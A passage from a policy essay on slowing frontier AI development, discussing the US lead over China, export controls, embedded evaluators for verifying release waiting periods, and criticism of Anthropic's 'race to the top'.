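A country that slows down alone may lose its lead. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies did not slow down, that lead would last only one to two years. A rule that took three years to come into force would arrive after Chinese models had caught up. Amodei rejects a full pause mainly because of this risk and the benefits he expects from AI.

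Amodei proposes slowing China too, through tighter chip export controls, while seeking an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the three export bills Amodei endorses and thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. That seems right for a 60-day wait, which would use up about a third of a six-month lead. It is much less clear that the lead is large enough for a limit that halves the rate of progress for years, unless China accepts one too.

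IFP recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI. But Amodei proposes both tighter export controls and cooperation with China, and the controls may make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate.

### Verification

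None of these limits works if a company can secretly ignore it. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verification, because they could check what a company does with an unreleased model instead of relying on its reports. To enforce a waiting period, for example, they would have to confirm that no research team used the new model during those weeks. They could look at access records and interview staff, but might struggle to tell safety research from capability research when the same experiment serves both.

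Evaluators also need more independence than METR had, since Anthropic could redact the evidence. A legal regulator could keep the evidence confidential and publish only whether the company had complied. The public would have to trust the regulator's judgement, but competitors would learn less from what it published.

Verification is harder between countries. China is unlikely to admit American evaluators to its laboratories, and the United States is no more likely to admit Chinese ones. Large data centres are visible, so governments might first agree to limit computing power, even though it is a worse measure of a model's ability than loss or test results.

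### Whether the limits are too weak

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company announced the delay amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it leads the field and others copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz answers that even Anthropic's standard is "still woefully inadequate", and that its race to superintelligence induces others to race too. If he is right, a rule that made every company behave like Anthropic would leave most of the danger in place.

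The arithmetic supports part of this criticism. A two-week wait per model and a single six-week delay fall far short of the slowdown of more than a third that a three-year rule would need in the opening example. Amodei's thresholds could slow progress that much, but only if someone is willing to stop a valuable model for as long as the safety work takes. A weak limit may still be worth having if it establishes the measurements, the evaluators and the legal power to stop a model. A regulator with those in place could extend a 14-day wait to 90 days much faster than a legislature could write the first rule.
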